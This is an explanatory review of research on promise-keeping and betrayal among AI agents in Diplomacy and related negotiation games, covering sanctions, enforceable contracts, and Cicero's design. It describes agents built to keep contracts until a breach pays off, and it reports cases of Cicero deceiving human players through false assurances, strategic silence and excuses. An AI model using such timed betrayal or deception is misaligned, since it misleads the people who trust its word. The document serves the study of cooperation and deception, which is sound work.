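Suppose Green has broken its treaty with Red. If Red carries on with its own plans, it has a 15% chance of winning and Green has 30%. If Red turns on Green, the figures are 12% and 20%. A Baseline Negotiator would carry on, because 15 is more than 12. A Sanctioning Agent subtracts Green's chance from its own, which gives 15 − 30 = −15 if it carries on and 12 − 20 = −8 if it turns on Green, so it turns on Green. This lowers Red's chance by three points and Green's by ten. The seven players' chances add up to 100%, so the other five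 gain the thirteen points that Red and Green lose, without doing anything.

Red also judges contracts with third parties by the new measure, so a treaty that frees Blue to attack Green becomes more attractive. Red still keeps every contract it signs. It reacts only to breaches against itself, so if Green breaks a contract with Blue, Red doesn't change its behavior.

The researchers ran seven-player games with one to six Conditional Deviators, which break a contract whenever doing so looks even slightly better, and filled the other seats with one kind of defender. Binary Negotiators sharply reduced the deviators' advantage under both protocols, though deviators could still win more often when there were few Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning Agents did better, and when they held a majority of the seats (at least four), a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent.

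The number of defenders matters because each victim retaliates on its own. A deviator that cheats six Sanctioning Agents faces retaliation from all six and has no one left to make agreements with. If it cheats the only defender in the game, it can still make agreements with the five other deviators, which don't retaliate. Among honest players the defences are never triggered, so defenders keep all the gains from contracts.

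However, the defences did not stop the Conditional Deviators from breaking agreements, because punishment only deters a partner that can foresee it or learn from it. The Conditional Deviators' value function ignores promises, so they cannot foresee the punishment. They break an agreement for the first small gain available and are punished for the rest of the game.

### A deviator that learns to wait

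Kramár and colleagues therefore built a *Learned Deviator*, which keeps all its contracts until conditions favour a breach and then behaves like a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game. It watches two quantities. The gain from breaking, $\phi$, is the estimated value of its best move minus the value of its best move that keeps its contracts, which is much the same as what Shi and colleagues call temptation. The other quantity, $\psi$, measures how much the deviator has to fear from retaliation. If $V_i$ is the deviator's chance of winning after the breach and $V_j$ is that of its strongest contract partner, then

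$$\psi = \min(V_j,\; 1 - V_i - V_j).$$

The first term is small when even the strongest partner is too weak to do much harm. The second, the combined chance of all the remaining players, is small when the game has become a contest between the deviator and one partner. That partner already wants to weaken the deviator, so it has little extra punishment to offer. If the deviator has a 20% chance, its partner 25% and the others 55%, $\psi$ is 25%. If the deviator has 45% and its partner 50%, $\psi$ is only 5%, even though the partner is strong.

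The deviator switches on the first turn when $\phi$ is above one threshold and $\psi$ is below another. To find the best pair of thresholds, the researchers tried a grid of values, playing more than 40,000 games for each pair with one deviator against six Sanctioning Agents. The best settings gave these results:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
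| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Wins in games with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage in win rate over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

This advantage is tiny, so the threat of punishment has made the optimistic forecast almost true. If the wins in each game add up to one, a 1.7% advantage means the deviator wins about 14.5% of games and each Sanctioning Agent about 14.25%. Based on the ratios in the earlier experiment, a lone Conditional Deviator among trusting negotiators would win between a quarter and a third of games.

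The 53.1% overstates what the breach itself achieved. The deviator waits for a favourable position to break the agreement, and $\psi$ is bound to be low when the deviator is already close to winning, so it would have won some of those games honestly.

A partner who looked only at the deviator's record would put $p$ at 0.998, but that estimate is wrong for every contract, because the deviator always complies until the thresholds are met and breaks its word on the turn when they are. In the border example, Red would rely on the 99.8% record and move its units away every time, including on the turn when Green attacks. A longer record doesn't help, since it only adds turns on which the deviator would not have benefited from breaking its word.

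A Sanctioning Agent also makes this mistake, since it assigns zero probability to a breach by any partner that has not yet cheated it. The deviator computes $\phi$ and $\psi$ from policy and value networks that the defenders also have, so a defender could run the same calculation from its partner's side and guard its border on the dangerous turns, but none of the agents in the study did this.

Kramár and colleagues note that human *Diplomacy* players, like this agent, sometimes keep their promises until one crucial breach near the end. In Sajja and Zimmermann's catering experiment, the programmed partner stopped honoring the agreement once it was cheated, much like a Binary Negotiator. The threat of stopping doesn't deter a customer from withholding the last payment after the last delivery, because the supplier has nothing left to withhold.

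Language models can punish partners this way themselves, though some are slow to start. Sajja and Zimmermann also paired them with a partner that broke the contract from the beginning. The models eventually stopped complying in 89.5% to 100% of the games where they had been cheated. As a supplier, GPT-5.6-Sol lost no profit, while Claude Opus 5 kept buying ingredients for a while and lost an average of 19.6 units.

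### Why punishers may stop punishing

Kramár and colleagues call a population of Sanctioning Agents only a near-equilibrium, meaning that its members have a small incentive to change their behaviour. They may be tempted to copy the Learned Deviator and gain its 1.7%, or to stop sanctioning. In the example above, Red lost three points by punishing Green, while the bystanders gained thirteen. An agent that trains only to win more games will tend to leave sanctioning to others, and if all the agents do this, the deterrent disappears. Sanctioners give up nothing while everybody complies, but they give up more as breaches become more common, which is when the group most needs sanctions.

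The difficulty is less severe in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the game researchers most often use to study cooperation. In each round, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Against a partner who keeps defecting, a victim who retaliates by defecting gets 1 instead of 0, so punishing the partner also raises the victim's own payoff. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability $\delta$. Steady cooperation then earns a player $2/(1-\delta)$ in total, on average. Cheating once and then facing permanent retaliation earns $3 + \delta/(1-\delta)$, which is higher only if $\delta$ is below one half.

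The same sum may explain why breaches in *Diplomacy* come late. As the game nears its end, fewer turns remain in which to punish a breach, which has the same effect as a falling $\delta$. Bachrach and Kramár suggest playing many games against the same opponents, or adding a trust and reputation system, so that a breach near the end of one game would still have consequences.

### Binding contracts against penalties

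If the victims will not reliably punish a breach, an outsider can enforce the agreement instead. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of doing this in a small game called Gifting. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. The player with the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, shared if there is a tie for first.

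Giving a chip to another player only helps a rival, so three agents that learned by trial and error soon discarded all their chips and tied at 1/3 each. Two players who exchanged chips would get 1/2 each, but either could do better by accepting a chip and giving none back. One learner did begin to give chips when the researchers replaced another with a bot that copied whatever it did. The agents could therefore learn to cooperate with a reliable partner, but not with one another.

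The researchers then let players offer contracts, each naming a partner and an action for each of the two players. If two players made matching offers, the game forced both to carry them out, using the same masking that a Baseline Negotiator applies when it simulates a deal. Two agents with access to contracts now regularly shared the prize and shut out a third agent without access.

In another version of the game, players could break their contracts. A player that failed to do what it had promised within six steps lost 1 point, as much as the prize for winning outright. Training became harder, because an agent can avoid the penalty either by keeping its contracts or by never signing any. Early in training an agent's moves are nearly random, so it breaks many contracts and learns that signing is bad. By the time it plays sensibly, it has stopped offering contracts and cannot discover that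 it could now keep them. To prevent this, Hughes and colleagues made agents offer a randomly chosen contract with a probability of at least one half during training.

With that help, agents first signed contracts to throw chips away together, and later contracts to exchange gifts. Two of the three would then share the prize. But they gave less than agents with binding contracts did. Hughes and colleagues think this is probably because agents did not always keep their contracts, so some of the old fear and greed remained. A penalty raises $p$, but not necessarily to 1. It also doesn't change $L$ unless the victim receives the money.

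### Contracts that language models write for themselves

The agents in Gifting chose from a fixed menu of contracts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether enforcing contracts helps when language models negotiate the terms themselves. Two players cross a four-by-four board, and entering a red or blue square uses up a chip of that colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips for the neutral squares. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who never reaches it scores nothing.

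In the main version of the game, players promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but can refuse when the partner reaches the square in question. They can't swap chips instead. The recorded breach rate also includes players who had run out of chips. On 20 of the 80 boards, neither player can finish without the other's help. On 40, only one needs help, and on the other 20, neither does.

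Wyse and colleagues compared this non-binding exchange with three kinds of contract that players could negotiate before the first move. In a *programmatic* contract, a judge model turned the agreement into a list of squares and who would pay for each, and the game made the payments automatically. If a payer had no chip left, its score fell to zero. A *natural-language* contract was the negotiation itself, which the judge reread before each move to decide whether the agreement covered that move. A *points* contract transferred part of a player's 20 points to its partner when the player reached the goal, and did not affect movement.

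Six models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two sizes of Qwen 3, each played against a copy of themselves. These are averages over all six models and all boards:

| Arrangement | Share of the highest possible joint score | Both players finished | Non-binding promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.77 | 60% | 32% |
| Programmatic contract | 0.89 | 79% | 29% |
| Natural-language contract | 0.75 | 57% | 33% |
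| Points contract | 0.78 | 62% | 30% |

Programmatic contracts clearly helped, but the last column hardly changes. Players with a contract could still make ordinary promises about squares it left out. They made 38% fewer of these promises than players without a contract, but broke them about as often. The contracts worked by making important promises impossible to break, without making the models more trustworthy about the rest.

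The benefit was also uneven. GPT-4.1 and its copy both finished in 43% of games without a contract and 76% with a programmatic one. This rate rose from 26% to 68% for the smaller Qwen model and from 44% to 80% for the larger one. It changed by four points or less for the other three models, which had already done well without a contract. Breach rates do not explain this pattern, since GPT-4.1 broke 23% of its promises without a contract and LLaMA Scout, which gained nothing, broke 53%. Contracts may have helped some models partly by making them plan a joint route in advance. Most models played each board only once per type of contract, so small differences between them mean little.

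More surprisingly, players did worse with natural-language contracts than with no contract. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a programmatic contract and 46% with a natural-language one. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 of the four squares the two players needed between them in each game, so the rest had to come from ordinary promises. Players with natural-language contracts accepted only half as many of these promises as players with programmatic contracts, 0.7 per game against 1.4. When they declined an exchange, they cited the existing contract in their reasoning 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with programmatic contracts. Wrongly approved moves can't explain the gap in completion rates, because the judge made only 3 mistakes in 1,155 approvals.

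Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models were anchored too strongly to what they had agreed in conversation. The models treated a contract that covered part of the journey as though it covered all of it. They did the same in a version where players swapped chips on the spot and had no promises to break. On boards where each player needed the other, the models earned 93% of the highest joint score without a contract and 64% with a natural-language one. An agent can therefore do worse by relying too much on an agreement, even when its partner complies fully.

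Where only one player needed help, programmatic contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. About 6% of games on these boards left both players better off with a programmatic contract than they would have been alone, compared with none without a contract. Enforcement sets $p$ to 1, but the stronger player still has no reason to sign unless $G$ is greater than $d$.

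Points contracts had little effect overall, but they reduced promise-breaking in one situation. On some boards, one player controls both squares next to the goal and no longer needs its partner once its own route is secure. Without a contract, these players broke 30% of their promises at those squares. When they stood to receive points if the partner finished, they broke 21%.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared

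*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared enforceable contracts with other ways of sustaining cooperation, using the same models throughout. The six entrants included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was instructed to maximise its own points. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. In all four games, individual interest conflicts with the common good.

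Under *repetition*, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round. With the payoffs given earlier, this makes steady cooperation worth 10 points and cheating 7. Under *reputation*, players changed partners every round and saw a record of each new partner's recent behaviour. In the other two conditions, the models designed the rules themselves by proposing and voting on mediators or contracts.

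A *mediator* is a third party that chooses moves for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everybody can read. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate, which gives each of them 2, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. The players then have to trust only the mediator, not each other.

A *contract* here is a set of payments between players that depend on what they do. Suppose anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the victim 1.5. The defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating, and the victim's rises from 0 to 1.5. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other player does, and any payment above 1 would have this effect. The victim's payoff after a breach, $L$, is also now higher than the 1 it would get if both defected, so it can accept the deal without estimating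 $p$.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these mechanisms, provided that the game is likely enough to continue and, in the case of reputation, that the record reaches back to a partner's earlier partners. (Everybody defecting remains an equilibrium too.) In practice the results differed widely. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates, the models averaged:

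| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the history of a partner's partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more than average become more common over 1,000 steps. Selection removed the few cooperators when there was no mechanism, but when there was one, it removed the models that played badly, such as GPT-4o, which often declined to delegate to a mediator even when delegating could only help it. The near-perfect scores therefore describe a population of capable players, and the middle column is more relevant to a company whose agent may meet anybody.

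Selection strengthened cooperation here, while Kramár and colleagues expect it to erode sanctioning. The difference is probably that a Sanctioning Agent has to give up part of its own chance of winning to enforce an agreement. The system carries out contracts and mediators' plans without any sacrifice by the players, and in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma retaliation is in the victim's own interest.

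One good proposal was often enough to get everyone to join. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts that models proposed made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did. Success rates were lower in the trust game, at 83% for Claude and between 50% and 67% for every other model.

Enforceable contracts relieved agents of the worry about being cheated, but the terms they agreed to were not always fair. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everybody had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Full cooperation gives the group its highest total, so a player can earn more than it would under full cooperation only at another's expense. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude was sometimes too generous.

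### What enforcement costs and what it cannot cover

In all these experiments, the game itself handled enforcement, free of charge and with a complete record of who had done what. Outside a game, somebody has to build a system to do this. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes one that holds the money and documents covered by a contract and controls the agent's access to its tools. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract, and the system blocks the action if the proof fails its check. The system can also release a payment as soon as the agent proves that the work is complete, which would stop a customer from withholding the last instalment.

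The guarantee does not depend on the agent's honesty, but it has other requirements. The parties must write the contract in a formal language that a machine can check. The agent must find a proof for every step, which can take a lot of searching even when the proof is easy to check. Both sides must also trust the checker, the software around it and its description of what each tool does.

Some promises, such as finding a hotel that suits a family, can't be checked by a formula. The parties would instead appoint an expert, which could be a particular model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as true. The system then enforces that verdict even if it is wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that enforcement also can't fix an agreement whose terms are wrong.

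Preventing an action is easier than compelling one. A system of this kind can stop a travel agent from overspending, but it can't make the agent find a room. If the deadline passes, the client gets back the fee it set aside for the agent but still has no trip. Payments between players also have limits. Tewolde and colleagues observe that a person attached to an object cannot transfer its full value to someone else, and in *Diplomacy* a player can't pay a betrayed ally with a share of the victory.

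Enforcement can also harm people outside the contract. In Gifting, the two agents that shared the prize left the third with nothing. Companies that fix prices would also benefit from reliable contracts, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion.

A simpler alternative is to tell agents to keep their word. Such instructions made breaches much rarer in the catering experiment, but Sajja and Zimmermann found that the more honest agents also earned less. Customers' earnings fell towards those of a programmed customer that always complied unless cheated, and suppliers earned much less than the equivalent programmed supplier. An owner who cares only about profit would be tempted to delete the instruction, and the other party usually cannot check whether it is still there.

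## Predicting a partner from its words and its interests: Cicero

People who negotiate seldom submit their promises to a mediator or a proof checker, so an agent that bargains with them has to estimate $p$, the probability of compliance, itself. Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, does this while playing the full game of *Diplomacy* with people in ordinary English. Unlike the negotiators that Kramár and colleagues built, which treat every agreement as a binding contract, Cicero has only conversations to rely on. It predicts a partner's move from what people usually do after such a conversation and from what the partner would gain by doing something else, without ever deciding whether a particular message is true.

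### How a false claim of agreement steers an imitator

The simplest way to predict people is to imitate them. To build Cicero, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*) obtained 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included conversation, with almost 13 million messages in total. They trained a neural network to predict the players' orders from the board, the recent moves and the conversation. People often make the move they have just agreed on, so the network learned to predict that they would.

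Unfortunately, the network also learned to predict a move whenever someone mentions an agreement to make it. In one position, it gave a probability of about 94% that England would move an army by sea to Norway. The researchers then added a message from Russia thanking England for agreeing to move the army to Belgium instead, which Russia would much prefer. England had not agreed to anything, but the network now gave a probability of 85% that the army would go to Belgium.

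Human players rarely thank each other for agreements that don't exist, so the training data contained few examples of the trick. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the network treats the message as a cause of the move, when in the data both result from an earlier agreement. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a player claims to be glad that the agent has agreed to leave Paris. The agent may then leave, even if this is an obvious blunder.

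An agent that chooses its own moves by imitation can therefore act on an agreement it never made. If it also predicts its partners by imitation, a partner can raise $p$ just by sounding committed, without giving anything up.

### Weighing words against interests

Cicero keeps the imitation network but uses its prediction only as a starting point, called the *anchor policy* and written $\tau$. It then adjusts the prediction with piKL, a method that Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed for games without conversation. The method assumes that each player seeks a high expected value while staying close to the anchor policy. Formally, the player picks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

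$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to the player, given how the others are likely to play. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when $\pi$ and $\tau$ are identical. The number $\lambda$ sets how large the penalty is for departing from the anchor.

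If the player shifts a little probability onto action $a$, the total changes at the rate $Q(a) - \lambda\log(\pi(a)/\tau(a)) - \lambda$. At the maximum this rate must be the same for every action, since otherwise the player could gain by moving probability from one action to another. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Suppose a partner has promised to retreat, and the anchor policy, which takes the promise into account, gives retreat a probability of 0.9 and attack 0.1. Attacking is worth 0.1 more to the partner than retreating. This is a large incentive, because Cicero measures value as a share of the game's total score of 1, and the average player gets one seventh, or about 0.14. The formula multiplies the probability of attack by $\exp(0.1/\lambda)$ and then rescales the two numbers to add up to 1.

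| $\lambda$ | Multiplier for attack | Weight of attack, against 0.9 for retreat | Predicted chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 0.27 | 23% |
| 0.03 | 28.0 | 2.80 | 76% |

When $\lambda$ is 1, the forecast stays close to the 10% that the conversation suggested. When $\lambda$ is 0.03, the partner's interests outweigh its promise. So $\lambda$ measures how far the agent takes words at face value. In the earlier border example, Red should march its units away only if $p$ is above 5/9. With these forecasts, it would march them away if $\lambda$ were 1 or 0.1 but keep them at home if $\lambda$ were 0.03, after reading the same message.

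This is why Cicero does not need a lie detector. An honest promise and a false one that read alike produce the same anchor policy, so the forecast then depends on how much the partner would gain by breaking the promise. If the partner gained nothing by attacking, the forecast chance of an attack would stay at 10% for any $\lambda$. A Baseline Negotiator would put that chance at zero in every case.

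### Allowing for different kinds of partner

The best $\lambda$ varies from player to player. Jacob and colleagues used a related search method in chess and predicted stronger players best with a weaker pull towards the anchor, which fits the idea that stronger players act more on the value of a move. In *Diplomacy* without messages, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did and played much better.

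Cicero therefore uses a range of values, a refinement it shares with the agent in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). It treats six values of $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.3, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as six equally likely types of player. Applying the formula to each type and averaging the results gives these forecasts for the partner who promised to retreat:

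| Partner's gain from attacking | Anchor gives attack 10% | Anchor gives attack 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 54% |

Moving the anchor from 90% to 99% with a more convincing promise lowers the predicted chance of a very tempting attack only from 69% to 54%. The three types with the lowest $\lambda$ would attack almost regardless of what they have said. This limits what a liar can achieve by talking, but it limits an honest partner too, because no ordinary reassurance will make Cicero confident when the partner would gain so much from a breach. When the gain is only 0.01, the forecast is 39% even with the weaker promise.

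These figures leave out two adjustments. Cicero raises $\lambda$ when the outcome is very uncertain, because the team had the informal impression that people in such positions respond less to a given difference in value. It also multiplies $\lambda$ by ten on the first turn, so that it predicts the usual variety of human openings.

The partner's gain from attacking, which the example also treats as fixed, depends on whether Cicero leaves its own border open. So Cicero estimates both players' policies together. In each of 256 rounds, it computes each player's response to the other's average policy so far and adds that response to that player's average.

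Cicero runs this procedure separately with each of the other six players, using only its conversation with that player. Otherwise, its forecast for France might depend on something it had told Austria in private. Cicero then combines the six forecasts, giving more weight to combinations of moves that players often coordinate in private.

To save time, the planner considers only 35 possible actions for each player. It collects 60 candidates, half of them from a policy that ignores conversation, and keeps the 35 that the anchor rates most likely. This may exclude an attack that seems very unlikely after a friendly conversation, and piKL cannot predict an excluded action, however profitable it would be.

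### Three replies from England

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the method with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, though both would benefit from disengaging. Cicero has just proposed that they stop, so that England can concentrate on Russia and Cicero on Italy. The researchers tried three replies from England.

If England agrees to leave the English Channel as long as Cicero's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England will retreat. Cicero then withdraws its fleet as agreed and begins to move its armies away from the coast. If England instead replies that it cannot trust Cicero after fighting it all game, Cicero predicts with about 90% probability that England will attack, so it keeps its armies on the coast and sends its fleet against Edinburgh.

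In the last version, England agrees but asks Cicero to pull its armies out of Kiel and Holland as well. Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because it would be too vulnerable without them. This resembles Red signing the treaty and still guarding its border. If England was sincere, this caution has a drawback, because Cicero did only part of what England asked.

### How closely Cicero keeps to its own words

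For its own move, Cicero chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$u(a) + 0.003\,\log \tau(a),$$

where $u(a)$ is the action's expected value against the forecasts for the other players, and $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a person in Cicero's seat would choose it after the same conversations. The 0.003 plays the part of $\lambda$ and lies near the bottom of the range that Cicero uses for others. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted the conversation to shape what Cicero expects from people, while leaving it free to avoid a move that people would probably make but that is bad.

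This limits the effect of Russia's false thanks. Suppose that after the message the anchor gives Belgium 85% and Norway 15%. Belgium then gets a bonus over Norway of $0.003 \times \ln(85/15)$, or about 0.005, so Cicero still goes to Norway if Norway is worth more than Belgium by a larger amount than that.

The same arithmetic applies to promises that Cicero really made. If people in its position would keep a promise 90% of the time and break it 10%, keeping it earns a bonus of $0.003 \times \ln 9$, or about 0.0066, which is less than a twentieth of an average player's score. Cicero will break its word for any gain larger than this bonus. It therefore expects promises to bind many of its partners more tightly than they bind Cicero.

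Cicero's limited honesty comes mostly from planning before it speaks. The planner chooses moves for Cicero and the player it is addressing, then a 2.7-billion-parameter language model writes a message to fit them. To teach the model to match messages to moves, the team labelled old messages with the moves they implied, using a network trained mainly on honest turns. They selected these turns by discarding the 5% that looked most deceptive, judging by how likely the other player was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

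Cicero's messages can still turn out to be false. It makes a new plan every time it sends or receives a message and plays the latest one at the end of the turn, so it may drop a plan it has already announced. For later turns, the moves behind a message, including any it promises, come from a network that imitates people, without any planning.

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute this, citing transcripts of its games. In one, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, told England it would help defend that sea, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. Elsewhere it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Park and colleagues chose these examples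 because they were deceptive, so these cases show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often.

Cicero also misled people by saying nothing. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that Cicero usually stopped writing to a player it planned to attack. It drafted messages that were honest about its intentions, but a filter rejected them because sending them would hurt Cicero's position. (The published version of this filter rejects only three of every eight drafts in sensitive situations, so other parts of the system probably contributed to the silence.) If the two were still allies on the next turn, Cicero often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time. People tended to accept this excuse as long as Cicero did not use it on them repeatedly.

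### Tests against imitators and people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the design in simulated games, placing one agent among six copies of another. Most pairings ran for 280 games. The imitation agents chose both their moves and the plans behind their messages by copying people. An agent equal in strength to its opponents scores 14.3% on average.

| Single agent | Score against six imitators | Score against six Ciceros |
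|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero neither sending messages nor using them in its plans | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Imitator | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitator sending about four times as many messages | 23.6% | 4.8% |

Sending extra messages worked extremely well against the imitators. The content of the messages hardly mattered, since Cicero did no worse against the imitators when the researchers removed the link between its messages and its plans. In human games, friendly behaviour goes with many friendly messages, so an imitator that receives many messages becomes friendly. A talkative opponent gained almost nothing extra against six Ciceros, which is good evidence that piKL removes this weakness.

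An agent that sent no messages and ignored those it received also did worse, scoring about a quarter less among six Ciceros than it otherwise would have. The experiment doesn't show how much of that loss came from each.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

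The other players did not know that one of them was a machine. Bakhtin and colleagues hid this partly because, in earlier experiments without conversation, some people had tried to identify the agent to attack it. The league result therefore reflects how people treat a player they believe is human. It also depends on everything Cicero does, including its tactics, so it does not measure how accurately Cicero predicted compliance.

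When one player supports another's move, the support is wasted unless the other player makes that move. Cicero and another player matched a support to a move an average of 2.6 times per game. The orders Cicero had planned each turn before any conversation would have produced 2.1 matches, so talking helped, but the human players averaged 3.5.

### Promises beyond the current turn

Cicero models only what a conversation implies for the current turn. It can estimate whether England will leave the Channel now, but not whether England will return a favour next year. It also does not model how its messages will affect its relationship with another player over the rest of the game, which Bakhtin and colleagues name as a limitation.

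The value function, which supplies $Q$ and $u$, does not account for promises, as in Kramár and colleagues' agents. An attack worth 0.01 more on the board therefore passes the 0.0066 threshold even if Cicero loses its only reliable ally as a result.

Cicero doesn't keep a trust score for its partners. Its anchor policy takes earlier messages and recent orders as input, so a past betrayal can change the forecast of a partner's moves, but only to the extent that players in the human training games moved differently after similar betrayals.

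### The 2024 reassessment

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, asked whether Cicero won through negotiation or tactics. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. The people knew they would play against a machine. Before each round of talks they recorded their planned moves, and they marked every message they sent or received as honest or not. Cicero won 20 of the games.

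The researchers also ran 180 games in which all seven players were copies of Cicero and three of them could send messages. Playing France rather than Russia gained a player 2.8 extra supply centres. The most useful form of communication gained 0.2 more than sending random messages from old games, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

An agent without conversation did markedly worse in the earlier simulations, but that agent also ignored what others said and faced six opponents who all talked. Here, four players were silent in every game. Together, the results suggest that a player does worse when it is the only one left out of the conversation, and that Cicero gains little from what it says.

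To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues counted how often a player adopted a suggested move that it had not been planning to make.

| Who made the suggestion | Adopted by people | Adopted by Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. Cicero was also hard to persuade, as expected of an agent that checks each suggestion against its own interests. But the count doesn't separate suggestions that would have harmed Cicero from good offers it turned down, so Cicero may have missed some profitable deals by resisting.

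Cicero kept its word more often than people did. A program that compared messages with the moves that followed found a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero, and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These rates are rough, because only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. They are also shares of all messages, many of which promised nothing, so they can't be used as values of $1-p$.

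The people in these games had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also judged each other poorly, catching only five of the 45 lies that people told one another.

People also lied more to Cicero than to each other, by their own account. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 273 lies to Cicero and 45 to people, which are about 5.3% of the messages people sent to Cicero and 2.0% of those they sent to each other. As shares of everything people sent, the figures are 3.7% and 0.6%, but these overstate the difference because people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people thought Cicero would not hold a grudge. If so, Cicero's lack of a model of relationships affects $p$ itself, because partners who expect no lasting consequences have less reason to comply.

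### Later uses of Cicero

Researchers have since used Cicero mostly for other purposes. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned it into an adviser that suggested moves and messages to human players. Over a dozen games, the advice helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes outdo them. The study doesn't directly test how well Cicero predicts compliance, because players could ignore the advice and some of it concerned tactics.

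*DipLLM* (2025) tests a newer language-model agent against Cicero, but in games without messages, where players cannot make explicit promises. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) addresses the question that Cicero does not, and uses Cicero's own value estimates to detect proposals that are probably deceptive.

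## Checking an offer by asking what happens if it is a lie

Cicero adjusts its own moves to what it expects a partner to do, but it never tells anyone that a message looks false. A human player who receives a doubtful offer might want such a warning. *Should I Trust You?* describes CTRL-D (*CounTerfactual RL against Deception*, where RL is reinforcement learning), a tool that Wongkamjan and colleagues built after studying Cicero. It looks for offers in *Diplomacy* that are too good to be true by comparing what happens if the sender keeps its promise with what happens if it doesn't. A warning is meant to create *friction*, meaning that the player stops to think before agreeing.

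### Bait, Switch and Edge

Suppose one player sends another an offer. The offer names an action that the sender wants the recipient to take and an action that the sender promises in return. The recipient can follow the proposal, or ignore it and play the action it would have played anyway. The sender can keep its promise, or break it by playing some other action. Cicero's value function estimates how well each player will do after any of these combinations. With $R$ for the recipient's estimated value and $S$ for the sender's, the three quantities that CTRL-D calculates are:

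$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Bait} &= R(\text{follow, keep})-R(\text{ignore, keep})\\
\text{Switch} &= R(\text{follow, keep})-R(\text{follow, break})\\
\text{Edge} &= S(\text{follow, break})-S(\text{ignore, break})
\end{aligned}$$

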